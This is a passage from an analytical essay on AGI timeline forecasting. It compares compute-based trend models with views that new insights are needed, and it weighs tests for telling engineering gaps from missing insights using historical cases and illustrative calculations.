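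They disagree widely about that level. In April 2026 Kokotajlo thought an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person one year would be enough, while the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* mentions an estimate by Lifland of about 130 years. Suppose, for illustration, that today's best model succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so task length would have to double about 11 times to reach one year.

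| Horizon required | Doublings | 5.5 months each | 4 months each | 4 months at first, each 10% shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11 | 5.0 years | 3.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 130 years | 18 | 8.3 years | 6.0 years | 2.8 years |
| Unlimited | no end | never | never | 3.3 years |

Raising the requirement 130-fold adds only seven doublings. The assumption in the last column matters more. The forecasters favour a trend that speeds up because they expect AI eventually to beat people at tasks of any length, and a steady exponential never reaches that point. According to METR, changing only the setting for how much easier each doubling becomes could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

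In the full model, progress depends on effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) rather than calendar time. Slower growth in chips or staff therefore delays the automated coder, and help from AI brings it forward. Algorithmic efficiency follows the Jones equation, so new ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises.

### Research taste as a smooth curve

Once coding is automatic, progress in the forecasters' model depends mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The forecasters assume that a top researcher gets about 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median one. They measure an AI's taste on the same human scale and assume it rises steadily as effective compute multiplies. They base the speed of that rise on how quickly AI systems have passed through the human range on other measures.

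An AI far above the human range would then choose much better experiments than people do. A commenter who summarised the equations calculated that an AI nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments about 50 times as valuable as those at the median, but said he had no idea whether that was realistic. With Lifland's median settings, taste alone does not produce runaway progress, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, however, the doublings get faster.

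If an insight is missing, this smooth curve probably doesn't show it. The model has no point where a system good at improving transformers fails to think of their replacement, and better research taste always produces more progress. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research as some new support. Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste in those results. But the tasks were verifiable, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents went wrong when they had no score to guide them.

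In December, Kokotajlo raised this problem among his doubts about the horizon trend, asking whether to model new paradigms as "a % chance per year of changing the slope". Neither the April update nor the August one describes adding such a term, which would need to specify the direction of the change as well as its probability. Suppose that the present trend would produce an automated coder in six years and that a new paradigm has an 8% hazard rate, or chance per year of arriving. If the paradigm only doubles the speed of the remaining work, there is a 38% chance of finishing early and no chance of finishing late. But if the trend stalls after four years until the paradigm arrives, the chance of finishing on time is only 27%, and the median becomes 10.7 years.

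The forecasters partly answer this in a footnote. They say that even if progress jumps suddenly, nobody knows when the jump will come, so the probability that it has happened should rise fairly smoothly over time. That is correct, but it can rise smoothly and still be either quick or very slow, and we can't tell from the history of the horizon trend how quickly a stalled trend would restart.

### What the forecasters add by hand

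With Lifland's settings in December, the model's median for an automated coder was late 2030 and its 90th percentile was 2062. He moved the median to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile to 2085, mainly because of possible data shortages and unnoticed mistakes in the model. A missing insight would presumably be one of those mistakes. His adjustment added about a year and a half to the median and 23 years to the 90th percentile, so his median alone doesn't show most of his allowance for such problems. Kokotajlo similarly left a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

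Kokotajlo and Lifland then shortened their forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had been growing faster than they expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

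By August they also had two other ways to estimate when the automated coder would arrive, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2-fold and thought an automated coder would correspond to about 20-fold. He assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, so growing from 1 to 19 would take 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. If the true uplift were 1.2-fold, near the top of what METR measured in a study that probably understated it, the wait would be 33 months.

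All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement makes a mistake about time horizons less worrying, but it is weaker evidence that no insight is missing. Each method extends the recent growth of the same systems, so none of the three records would show an obstacle that those systems haven't reached yet. The forecasters also admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards settings that confirmed their views. Brendan Halstead, who joined them for the August forecast, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and used 60%. All these forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

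### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 adjustable parameters. Thomas Kwa's METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, has eight and doesn't use time horizons. It follows the fraction *f* of AI research tasks that AI can do, which depends on effective compute *E*:

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E½ ÷ E)^v)

Here E½ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly further compute automates the rest. People then concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, which multiplies their productivity by 1 ÷ (1 − *f*). That factor is 2 at 50% automation and 100 at 99%.

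Going from 50% to 99% automation requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 99^(1/*v*). Kwa puts 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2, so the factor is between about 1,000 and 240 million. He assumed that in January 2026 efficiency was growing 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate the growth would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. The full model starts below 50% and allows for a later slowdown in compute growth and for the speed-up from automation. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

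Kwa cautiously assumes that AI never automates all of the work, that its horizon grows no faster than exponentially, and that its research taste never becomes superhuman. His model still gives a 300- to 3,000-fold increase in research output by 2035. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

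His exception for a wall covers the case of a missing insight. By a wall he means roughly that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, nobody makes an architectural breakthrough, and companies find nothing new worth scaling up. He thinks this is avoidable, since developers have already found four things to scale (pretraining, learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning for agents, and computation while answering), and one or two more might be enough. But the model assigns no probability to a wall, so its 2032 forecast assumes there won't be one.

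The formula also assumes that the last few tasks are like the rest. If the remaining 1% includes thinking of a new kind of model, people may not do it a hundred times faster just because they can spend all their time on it. Kwa also can't check the forecasting model against earlier years, because AI did too little research before 2025.

### Alexander's argument that a new paradigm may come soon

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander supposes, as the sceptics argue, that language models can never become AGI, and asks how long a new paradigm would take. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so he expects an equally revolutionary idea in about nine more.

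The rule follows from assuming that today is a random moment in the gap between two paradigms. There is then a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter of the gap. In that case at least three-quarters of it has passed, so the time left is at most a third of the time already gone. In general, if *a* years have passed since the last paradigm, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is:

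a ÷ (a + t)

With *a* = 9, the median is nine years and the 25th percentile is three. So Alexander says that even people who think AGI needs another idea as large as the transformer should see a 25% chance of getting it within about three years, roughly when other forecasters expect AGI without such an idea.

The answer depends heavily on which past advance we assume the missing one will resemble. The table applies the rule to four landmarks from his list, but he uses only the middle two.

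| The missing idea is as large as | Years since | 25% chance within | Median | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

Alexander justifies his choice by arguing that the brain is a neural network, so AGI will very likely use one too, and that critics like LeCun usually say the field went wrong at language models, not earlier. That makes the bottom row less relevant. But the rule estimates when the next large idea will arrive, and that idea might not be the one AGI needs. If the sceptics are right, the transformer was a revolutionary idea that was not enough. Someone could instead count from 1956, the field's first year, because researchers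 have been looking for a sufficient set of ideas since then. Seventy years without success gives a median wait of 70 more years and a 12.5% chance of success within ten.

More than one idea may be missing. If AGI needs two independent ideas and each follows the nine-year rule, the chance of having both within ten years is 28%, compared with 53% for a single idea, and the median wait rises to almost 22 years.

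The rule is also unreliable at particular moments. In 2018, a year after the transformer, it would have implied an 89% chance of an equally large idea by 2026, and Alexander doesn't think there has been one. In 2009, just before modern deep learning took off, it would have implied only a 2% chance of an advance as large as the multi-layer perceptron within a year. These errors balance out over randomly chosen dates, but nobody can check whether 2026 is a typical date.

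An ordinary average of the same history gives a less hopeful forecast. Alexander's list has three advances since the first neural networks of the 1950s that are at least as large as the transformer, including the transformer itself. Three in about 70 years is a rate of 4.3% a year, which gives a median wait of 16 years and a 35% chance of another such advance within ten. That chance is still far from negligible, and the average includes decades when the field was tiny.

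Alexander anticipates the objection that ideas get harder to find. He answers that fields also gain researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant, and that the AI field's workforce is growing exceptionally fast and will soon include AI systems. Computer chips fit this pattern, since a growing research effort kept their density on trend. They are weaker evidence that more effort would produce a single large idea sooner, because nobody has measured how strongly such ideas respond to effort.

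His other reply concerns the delay after a discovery. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but he says developers spent most of that time building up compute, which they now have. He seems right if the new method runs well on existing chips and can be trained on existing data. He adds that companies already have plenty of unused proposals and will try them if scaling stops working. They may, but backpropagation existed for a quarter of a century before researchers had the machines and data to show its value.

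### Forecasters who expect many insights

TsviBT, who writes about AI risk on the Alignment Forum, thinks AGI requires several ideas that are still missing, and that researchers have to find many of them one after another. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he gave a 3–10% chance of AGI within about 10 to 15 years and a median of around 2075, but stressed that these were rough guesses. He used "AGI" to mean something that affects the world in the way humanity does, by learning how to figure things out and using the results to build powerful technology.

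For a more formal forecast, he suggested starting from a mixture of Erlang distributions, each of which describes the total wait for a given number of random events that have to happen one after another. The table uses the invented 8% hazard rate for each insight.

| Insights needed in sequence | Median wait | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 years | 55% |
| 2 | 21 years | 19% |
| 3 | 33 years | 5% |
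| 5 | 58 years | 0.1% |

A forecaster who doesn't know how many insights are missing can take a weighted average of the rows. If one, two and three are equally likely, the chance within ten years is 26%, nearly all of it from the cases where only one or two are missing. Six insights have a median wait of 28 years if different teams can look for them at the same time, but 71 years if they have to be found in sequence.

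TsviBT argues that adding resources will help much less than people expect. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, said that the chance of AGI per year is unusually high now because developers are rapidly passing through the levels of compute it might require. TsviBT replied that this argument holds only if developers are scaling up every input AGI needs. In his view, one necessary input is a small number of great thinkers working on the nature of intelligence, and most new AI researchers extend existing ideas instead.

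He also objects to the idea that AGI must be close because nobody can name what would block it. Someone has to know how to build a bridge before it can stand, even if nothing is stopping it. Solving a named problem like continual learning may not help much, because the first working version is rarely the most powerful. For example, AlphaZero and human children both learn by playing against themselves or others, but children's play is far richer.

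These are good reasons not to infer too much from a list of solved problems. They don't establish how many ideas are left, and TsviBT says he has almost no idea. His view is hard to test. Asked in early 2025 what AI would not do soon, he named inventing many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, doing insightful science on its own, and matching the models of the time with 1/300 of the training data. The last is measurable, but the first two depend on who is judging. He had earlier suggested removing all mention of angular momentum from a model's training data to see whether it could learn the concept, but he later called this example confused.

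In 2025 he still held his basic view but warned against confidence in either direction. He thought a median around 2029 was overconfident without decisive private evidence, and so was a probability below 0.05% by that year.

In 2025 a few sceptics put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 well under 0.1%. Their definition was demanding, requiring a system to learn from as few examples as people do and to be as reliable, adaptable and creative. An automated coder that learned slowly would not qualify, so AI could take over programming in 2028 without proving them wrong. Even so, 0.1% over seven years works out to a chance of about one in 7,000 each year, whereas Davidson's central assumptions gave one in 365 after 65 years of failure.

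Such confidence requires believing both that language models have almost no chance of becoming AGI and that a new paradigm has almost no chance of going from conception to AGI in seven years. Critics dispute the second claim by pointing to language models. In 2018 the first GPT was an obscure paper, and seven years later its successors were passing exams meant for doctoral students. The sceptics reply that those successors still weren't AGI, and that backpropagation took about four decades to go from its first description to its great success in image recognition.

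LeCun's own estimate supports the sceptics' case a little. He published a plan for an alternative to language models in 2022, and in 2024 he said that reaching human-level AI with it would take at least a decade and probably much longer. That would be at least 12 years after the paper. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published a different plan in 2022 and later gave a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030, but he didn't make clear whether that included building it.

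These examples show that seven years would be fast, but they don't show that it is nearly impossible. The critics are also right that the count may need to start earlier, because the right idea may already be ten years old, in a paper that few people have read. In that case, much of the slow early work is done. Some of the sceptics' evidence is also out of date. In 2025 they cited agents that couldn't do useful work and low scores on ARC-AGI-2. Within about a year, programmers were relying on agents and the best models scored over 90% on that test.

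### What surveys of experts can add

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for when unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task, but 2116 for when all human occupations could be fully automated, according to the AI Futures Project. A machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do every occupation, so the second date should not be much later than the first. The answers also changed a lot depending on whether respondents estimated the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability. By contrast, an aggregate of two forecasting sites in December 2025 put the median for AGI at about 2030.

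A 2025 survey comes closer to asking about a missing insight. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* reports that 76% of the AI experts surveyed thought scaling was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. This is evidence that the field expects to need something more than scaling. But respondents may well call a 20% chance "unlikely", and the survey answer doesn't show how soon they expect the missing piece, so Alexander could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI in the 2030s.

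### A mixture of the two cases

A forecaster who is unsure whether an insight is missing can weight the forecast for each possibility by its probability and add the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that engineering is enough and AGI arrives in exactly three years. Otherwise AGI requires one new insight, which developers then take two years to scale up. The chance of AGI by year ten is therefore 50%, plus half the chance that the insight comes within eight years.

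Alexander's rule gives the insight a chance of 8 ÷ (9 + 8), or 47%, which brings the total to 74%. A constant hazard rate of 2% a year gives the insight a 15% chance, which brings the total to 57%.

| AGI by year | Alexander's rule | 8% hazard rate | 2% hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 54% | 51% |
| 5 | 63% | 61% | 53% |
| 10 | 74% | 74% | 57% |
| 20 | 83% | 88% | 65% |
| 30 | 88% | 95% | 71% |

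The median is three years in every column, although the columns are based on very different assumptions about what happens if engineering is not enough. Two forecasters can therefore publish the same median while disagreeing about how long the missing insight would take. If the chance that engineering suffices drops from 50% to 40%, the median rises to 3.8 years under Alexander's rule but to 11 years with the 2% hazard rate. A small disagreement about engineering can therefore put two forecasters' medians eight years apart if they both use the 2% rate.

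By year ten, the choice of rule matters about as much as a large change in the estimated chance that engineering suffices. Lowering that chance from 50% to 20% cuts Alexander's 74% to 58%, almost the same drop as switching to the 2% hazard rate.

The table leaves out any effect of resources on the search. Kokotajlo expects new paradigms to follow soon after AI speeds up research, so he would raise the hazard rate as agents improve. If agents quadruple research effort at the start and the hazard rate grows with the square root of effort, the rate doubles from 2% to 4%, and the chance of AGI by year ten rises from 57% to 64%. TsviBT would raise the rate much less, because he thinks extra workers barely speed up a sequence of insights.

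The forecasts would diverge if three years passed without AGI, which in this simple example would rule out the case where engineering is enough. The chance of AGI within the following seven years would be 41% under Alexander's rule and 13% with the 2% hazard rate. Real engineering projects overrun, so a forecaster shouldn't abandon the engineering case on the exact day. But anyone who now expects AGI within a few years could say in advance how much a delay would change their forecast, and which of these two numbers it would move towards.

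## Whether engineering and insight can be told apart

A forecaster who gives even odds that engineering is enough needs some idea of what would count as an insight. A definition helps only if people can apply it to real cases and agree on the answers. The programmes and breakthroughs of the last forty years are a fair test of a definition, because most of them are over.

### Kuhn's normal science

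Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science, drew the best-known line of this kind in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he argued that scientists mostly do normal science, working on puzzles supplied by a paradigm they accept. Occasionally a revolution replaces the paradigm. Michigan Tech's course notes, *Kuhn, Chapter 3*, list assurance that a solution exists as an essential feature of a puzzle, which makes Kuhn's puzzles a lot like engineering gaps. Chip designers had good grounds for such assurance each time they set out to double the number of transistors, but Lenat's team felt just as sure that Cyc would learn to read.

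Kuhn's critics complained that "paradigm" had no fixed meaning. In *The Nature of a Paradigm*, first published in 1970, Masterman (2014) counted at least 21 senses of the word in Kuhn's book. She thought the useful one was a paradigm as a device for solving puzzles, which can work before anyone has a theory behind it. The transformer fits this sense well, since nobody has a full theory of why it works. According to *Thomas Kuhn and Science Education*, Kuhn regretted in 1969 that his book could be "too nearly all things to all people".

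Kuhn then separated two meanings of "paradigm". Kindi explains in *Kuhn's Paradigms* that an "exemplar" is a concrete achievement that others take as a model, while a "disciplinary matrix" is the whole tradition built on it. The claim that AGI needs a new paradigm can be true in one sense and false in the other. OpenAI's o1 was a new exemplar, and competitors copied it within months, but they were still training transformers on large amounts of data. LeCun wants to replace language models but would still use deep learning. Two people can therefore agree about what has to change but disagree about whether to call it a new paradigm.

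### Whether new concepts are a separate kind of thing

People had much the same argument in the LessWrong thread *What are the strongest arguments for very short timelines*, which began around the end of 2024. Eli Lifland proposed forecasting when models would get top scores on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, and then estimating how long developers would need to close each remaining gap between those tasks and real AI research. The gaps he listed included longer projects, larger codebases and vaguer feedback.

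Steven Byrnes objected that doing well on RE-Bench doesn't require developing a new paradigm. If AGI requires one, he argued, automation runs into a "chicken-and-egg problem", because AI would take over the less important research and leave the important part to people.

Daniel Kokotajlo doubted that the line between old and new concepts would "hold up very well to philosophical inspection or continued ML progress". He said experts kept claiming that language models needed a new paradigm to do something, and that the models were doing it a year or two later. He asked whether the distinction was binary or a spectrum, and how anyone could measure progress along it.

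Byrnes conceded that he was "describing something as a binary when it's really a spectrum". But he thought the spectrum still ran from grunt-work to insight, and that AI might become less useful towards the insight end. He pointed out that technology has automated clockmaking much better than haircutting, and said it might be just as uneven across kinds of AI research. Another commenter criticized Kokotajlo's appeal to the record. He said that someone who lumped all abilities together could have been amazed when search engines let computers produce excellent poetry at a few keystrokes, even though people had written the poems.

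The concession does little to weaken Byrnes's argument. Loans also range from safe to risky without a sharp break, and a lender still has to know roughly where each one falls. Kokotajlo's demand for a measurement is harder to meet. Without one, anyone can defend the claim that a gap needs an insight by calling each new success grunt-work.

They also disagreed about whether cheap, fast experiments bring new paradigms sooner. Lifland guessed that they would, substantially, but Byrnes was sceptical.

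### Four tests and seven cases

Kokotajlo could use four possible tests to measure the difference between engineering and insight. The specification test is whether people could state the goal and a route to it beforehand. The resource test is whether more money, staff or compute sped up progress towards that goal. The prediction test is whether anyone could say roughly when success would come. The slope test is whether the change altered how performance grows with compute or only shifted its level. Halving the compute needed at every scale shifts the level, whereas the transformer changed the slope because its advantage kept growing as compute increased.

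If engineering gaps and missing insights could be cleanly separated, every gap would pass the first three tests and every missing insight would fail all three. Closing a gap would then shift only the level, while finding a missing insight would change the slope.

| Case | Goal and route stated beforehand | Resources sped it up | Arrival predictable | Slope changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Yes, but the route led only to the machines | Machines yes, usefulness hardly | Machines yes, intelligence no | No |
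| Cyc | Yes, but the route failed | More rules, no reading | No | No |
| Self-driving cars | Goal yes, route partly | Testing yes, repairs less | No | Perhaps, through learned driving |
| Transformer | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Reasoning models | Mostly, since the parts were in print | Yes, once the base models were good enough | Not from the trend | Yes, through a new use of compute |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Goal yes, route only for the harness | Unclear | No | Harness yes, training unknown |
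| Continual learning | Roughly, with several rival routes | Substitutes yes, the ability itself unknown | Not so far | Unknown |

The transformer comes closest to a clear case of insight. None of the rows is clearly engineering. Even self-driving cars, where most of the work was engineering, fail the prediction test badly.

Cyc is a hard case for the specification test. Lenat's team described their route in more detail than most engineers do, with staffing, costs and a date for the take-off, so on paper Cyc had a better specification than the self-driving car. Counting a route only if it works would classify Cyc correctly, but nobody could have applied that stricter test in 1985.

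The slope test gives an odd result for ARC-AGI-3. Keeping GPT-6 Astra's earlier reasoning made its score nearly perfect at every level of reasoning effort. This routine change to the harness greatly affected how the score grew with compute, so the test would classify it as an insight. This is partly because a score can't go above 100%, which flattens any curve near the top. Prediction loss, which researchers used to compare the transformer with older networks, is much less affected by this problem.

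The slope test and the resource test also give different results for the Chinchilla correction, which changed how developers divide compute between model size and text. It can accurately be called an insight under the slope test, because it altered the slope, and engineering under the resource test, because large budgets exposed the mistake and paid for the experiments that corrected it.

Scott Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten suggests another way the slope test could fail. He argues that when old methods stopped turning scale into results efficiently, new paradigms let scaling continue, and that the next one will probably start where language models stop and improve at the same rate. If he is right, the whole field's progress could look smooth even though it depended on a new insight. The transformer fits his account only partly, because older networks were still improving when it replaced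 them. But his argument is a good reason to apply the slope test to two methods trained side by side rather than to the whole field's trend.

### Simultaneous discovery

Insights may also be less random than they appear. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Ogburn and Thomas concluded that inventions come when a culture has accumulated the necessary parts, and that no single genius is indispensable.

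Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961. He reported 264 cases of multiple discovery, 179 of them by two people and 51 by three. He argued that even when only one person made a discovery, others would often have made it too, but scientists tend to drop a project when they read that a rival has finished it.

AI researchers have also reached the same idea independently. In the 1970s, Paul Werbos described using backpropagation to train networks, and in the mid-1980s David Parker, Yann LeCun, and Rumelhart and his colleagues each arrived at it. If ideas come when conditions are right, money can bring them sooner by improving those conditions, for instance with faster computers or better base models. Reasoning models seem to be an example.

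One objection is that such lists often count different discoveries as the same one. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained that Ogburn and Thomas grouped different inventions under one broad name. Two people who both invented "the steamboat," for example, may have built quite different machines. Some of the discoverers had also heard about each other's work.

A deeper objection is that chance alone would produce many multiples. The historian Derek de Solla Price pointed out in 1963 that Merton's counts look much like what blindfolded people would get picking apples. If 1,000 searchers each find one of 1,000 ripe ideas at random, about 368 ideas will have exactly one discoverer and 264 will have two or more, so over 40% of the ideas found will be multiples. But nobody will find the other 368, although they are just as ripe. Doubling the number of searchers would cut the missed ideas to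 about 135.

On Price's model, more researchers help, but any particular idea can still go undiscovered for a long time. We can't tell from the lists how often this happens, because they leave out ideas nobody has found.

In the LessWrong thread, Byrnes gave belief propagation as an example of an idea that came late. It calculates probabilities in a network of connected facts by passing messages between neighbours. Judea Pearl proposed it in 1982, but Byrnes noted that it would have run on a 1960s mainframe, or even an abacus. He doubted that more compute and automated assistants would have led to it sooner.

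Radford Neal, a statistician and computer scientist, replied that Robert Gallager had published the method in 1962 as a way to correct errors in transmitted data. Neal recognised in 1996 that the two methods were the same. According to another commenter, Gallager hadn't noticed how general his method was, while Pearl had wanted exact answers and so confined himself to problems whose connections form a tree. The breakthrough was to use the method as an approximation on all sorts of problems. An AI system that read every paper with a new problem in mind might have found Gallager's work decades earlier.

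This is probably the best argument that AI labour will help with insights, at least when the idea is already in print and nobody has recognised its use. It supports Byrnes's opponents less on ideas that nobody has written down. Belief propagation also counts against a simple theory of ripeness, since the necessary parts were available for two decades before Pearl used them.

### A few large steps or many small ones

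In a 2008 exchange of blog posts, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued about whether AI would advance in large steps or small ones. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into intelligence to matter most. He pointed out that small differences between human and chimpanzee brains had enormous consequences. Hanson replied that most innovation comes from many small improvements, and that intelligence depends heavily on a large stock of knowledge. He praised Cyc for taking the need for knowledge seriously. He attributed much of the human advantage over chimpanzees to culture, which lets people share what they learn.

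Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the dispute in 2017, after DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person without studying human games. Yudkowsky saw this as a simple, general method beating centuries of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson answered that Go was a single narrow task and that he expected occasional large advances on such tasks.

Language models support Hanson on some points and Yudkowsky on others. They needed a vast stock of knowledge, as Hanson thought, but acquired it with a fairly simple general method, as Yudkowsky thought. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of measured efficiency gains to two ideas, which favours Yudkowsky. Yet the transformer's advantage built up gradually as budgets grew, and rivals soon matched OpenAI's reasoning models, so no developer got far ahead because of one idea. That favours Hanson, whose main concern was whether a single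 project could suddenly get far ahead of everyone else.

The size of the steps largely determines whether a field passes the prediction test. Suppose a goal needs some number of ideas in sequence, each arriving at random. The numbers below are invented, and in every row the average total wait is 12.5 years, which is also the average wait for one insight with a hazard rate of 8% a year.

| Ideas needed | Average wait for each | 10% chance of finishing by | 90% chance of finishing by |
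|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 years | 1.3 years | 29 years |
| 10 | 15 months | 7.8 years | 18 years |
| 100 | 6.5 weeks | 10.9 years | 14.1 years |

Each idea in the bottom row is no easier to schedule than the one in the top row, but a manager could publish a road map for all hundred and mostly keep to it. This may be why the chip industry stayed on trend for decades even though its engineers had to keep inventing things. Predictable progress is therefore evidence that the missing ideas are small and numerous, not that the work needs none. The calculation also assumes a known number of ideas. Developers of self-driving cars didn't know how many kinds of rare failure they would meet, so they couldn't set a reliable date even though the work consisted of many small steps.

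Toby Ord thinks nobody knows whether AI needs only more engineering or also new insights. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he contrasts hill-climbing, where researchers make small changes to the current design and keep whatever helps, with rare creative ideas such as building intelligence from networks of simple units (connectionism). He says current models may be able to do the hill-climbing but haven't yet shown that they can produce such ideas. If hill-climbing is enough, he thinks progress could become explosive.

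### How solved problems get a new name

People often decide whether a gap was one of engineering or insight after somebody has closed it. In 2016 AlphaGo beat one of the world's strongest Go players. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* found no "genuinely novel insights or breakthroughs" in its algorithms and credited known techniques and superb software engineering. Nielsen's *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, published the same year, described the program as an advance with far-reaching consequences because it captured elements of human intuition. A commenter in the LessWrong thread agreed with Scientific American, saying that combining the techniques was clever engineering and looked like a breakthrough only in retrospect.

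These descriptions are factually compatible. Self-play, tree search and image-recognition networks all existed before AlphaGo, but nobody had shown that they would work so well together. The descriptions differ on whether discovering that a combination works counts as an insight. Almost nothing would count under a strict enough standard, since nearly every new idea has older parts.

The strict standard is tempting in hindsight. Once a problem is solved, anyone can list the steps, so it seems to pass the specification test. Ord describes a longer history of this in mathematics. Mathematicians once spent about half their time on numerical calculation, until machines took it over, and software later took over much of algebra. Ord now calls that work "relatively pedestrian" and finds inventing new questions and theories more impressive. He may well be right about which part is harder, but it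 is easier to rank them now that machines do the calculation.

Optimists can call an unsolved problem engineering just as easily as sceptics can call it insight. In the discussion *[Link] AlphaGo* (2016), a commenter recalled that when programs beat professionals at draughts and chess, people regarded search through huge numbers of possibilities as the foundation of intelligence, and everything beyond that as "just" a matter of engineering better heuristics. Go turned out to need a different way of judging positions.

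A selection effect would also mislead even people who never changed a label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI faces ten gaps. Six need only engineering, and all six close within five years. The other four each need an insight, which arrives at a hazard rate of 8% a year, so on average 1.3 of them close in that time. Engineering gaps then make up 82% of the 7.3 closed gaps, though they were only 60% of the original ten, and every gap still open needs an insight. An optimist who counts the closed gaps and a sceptic who counts the open ones will both find strong support for their views, but neither can infer from that count what share of the original gaps needed an insight.

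This weakens Kokotajlo's argument from past mistakes but doesn't refute it. Sceptics named particular abilities in advance, and language models then acquired them. Those mistakes are evidence against the sceptics' judgement, but weaker evidence about the gaps that remain after ten years of heavy spending.

### What can be judged beforehand

Once a gap has closed, people will be tempted to say it was obvious whether it needed engineering or insight. The remedy is to classify the gap while it is still open and write down what would change the classification. Researchers already disagree about how to classify continual learning. One answer in *What are the strongest arguments for very short timelines* describes self-directed learning as "fairly easy to reach" by giving models better memory and selectively retraining them, while Hassabis lists continual learning as unsolved and expects AGI to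 need another breakthrough or two.

The specification test can be applied in advance, but only in a limited form. Several teams could independently write down their routes, the intermediate results they expect and the results that would make them give up. Agreement among them would be mildly reassuring, though DARPA and MITI agreed on rules and logic in the 1980s. A small working example is better evidence. DeepSeek's researchers could see from o1 that reasoning models worked, which gave them the assurance that a solution exists, as Kuhn said of puzzles. The human brain shows that continual learning is possible, but it doesn't give engineers a comparable example of a route to it.

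The prediction test is nearly useless before the outcome is known. If an unsolved problem has the same chance of being solved each year, its expected completion date slips by a year every year, but the predicted date for self-driving cars slipped that way too.

The resource test works if researchers choose the right measure. The number of rules was the wrong measure for Cyc, because spending kept producing more of them. As another LessWrong commenter argued, an ability with a good benchmark becomes a target for developers and improves quickly, while the "gaps" are by definition the things that nobody measures well. Benchmarks will therefore overstate the speed of progress on everything else.

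A reasonable measure of continual learning is the number of corrections a model needs to learn an unfamiliar job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person needs 40 and a model needs 4,000. If a model trained with 100 times the compute needs 400, then at that rate another hundredfold increase would bring the number down to 40. The gap would then be an engineering problem, and somebody could calculate the price of closing it. If the larger model still needs 3,800, reaching 40 at that rate would take almost 90 further hundredfold increases, so the present method will not close the gap.

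The slope test can also be used early, but only on a method that already exists. HOPE, Google's network with fast and slow layers, has so far appeared only in small versions. Its developers could train it and a standard transformer at several sizes and see whether HOPE's advantage in learning new skills grows with size. A comparison at one size couldn't show whether HOPE has a better slope or only a higher level. Even with several sizes, predictions for larger models would be subject to the same kind of extrapolation error as the estimates for the transformer.

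A flat result on the resource test would be good evidence that something is missing, but it would not help predict how long finding it will take. Anyone who concluded in early 2024 that larger pretrained models would not solve the first ARC puzzles was right, but o3 solved most of them that December using a different approach.
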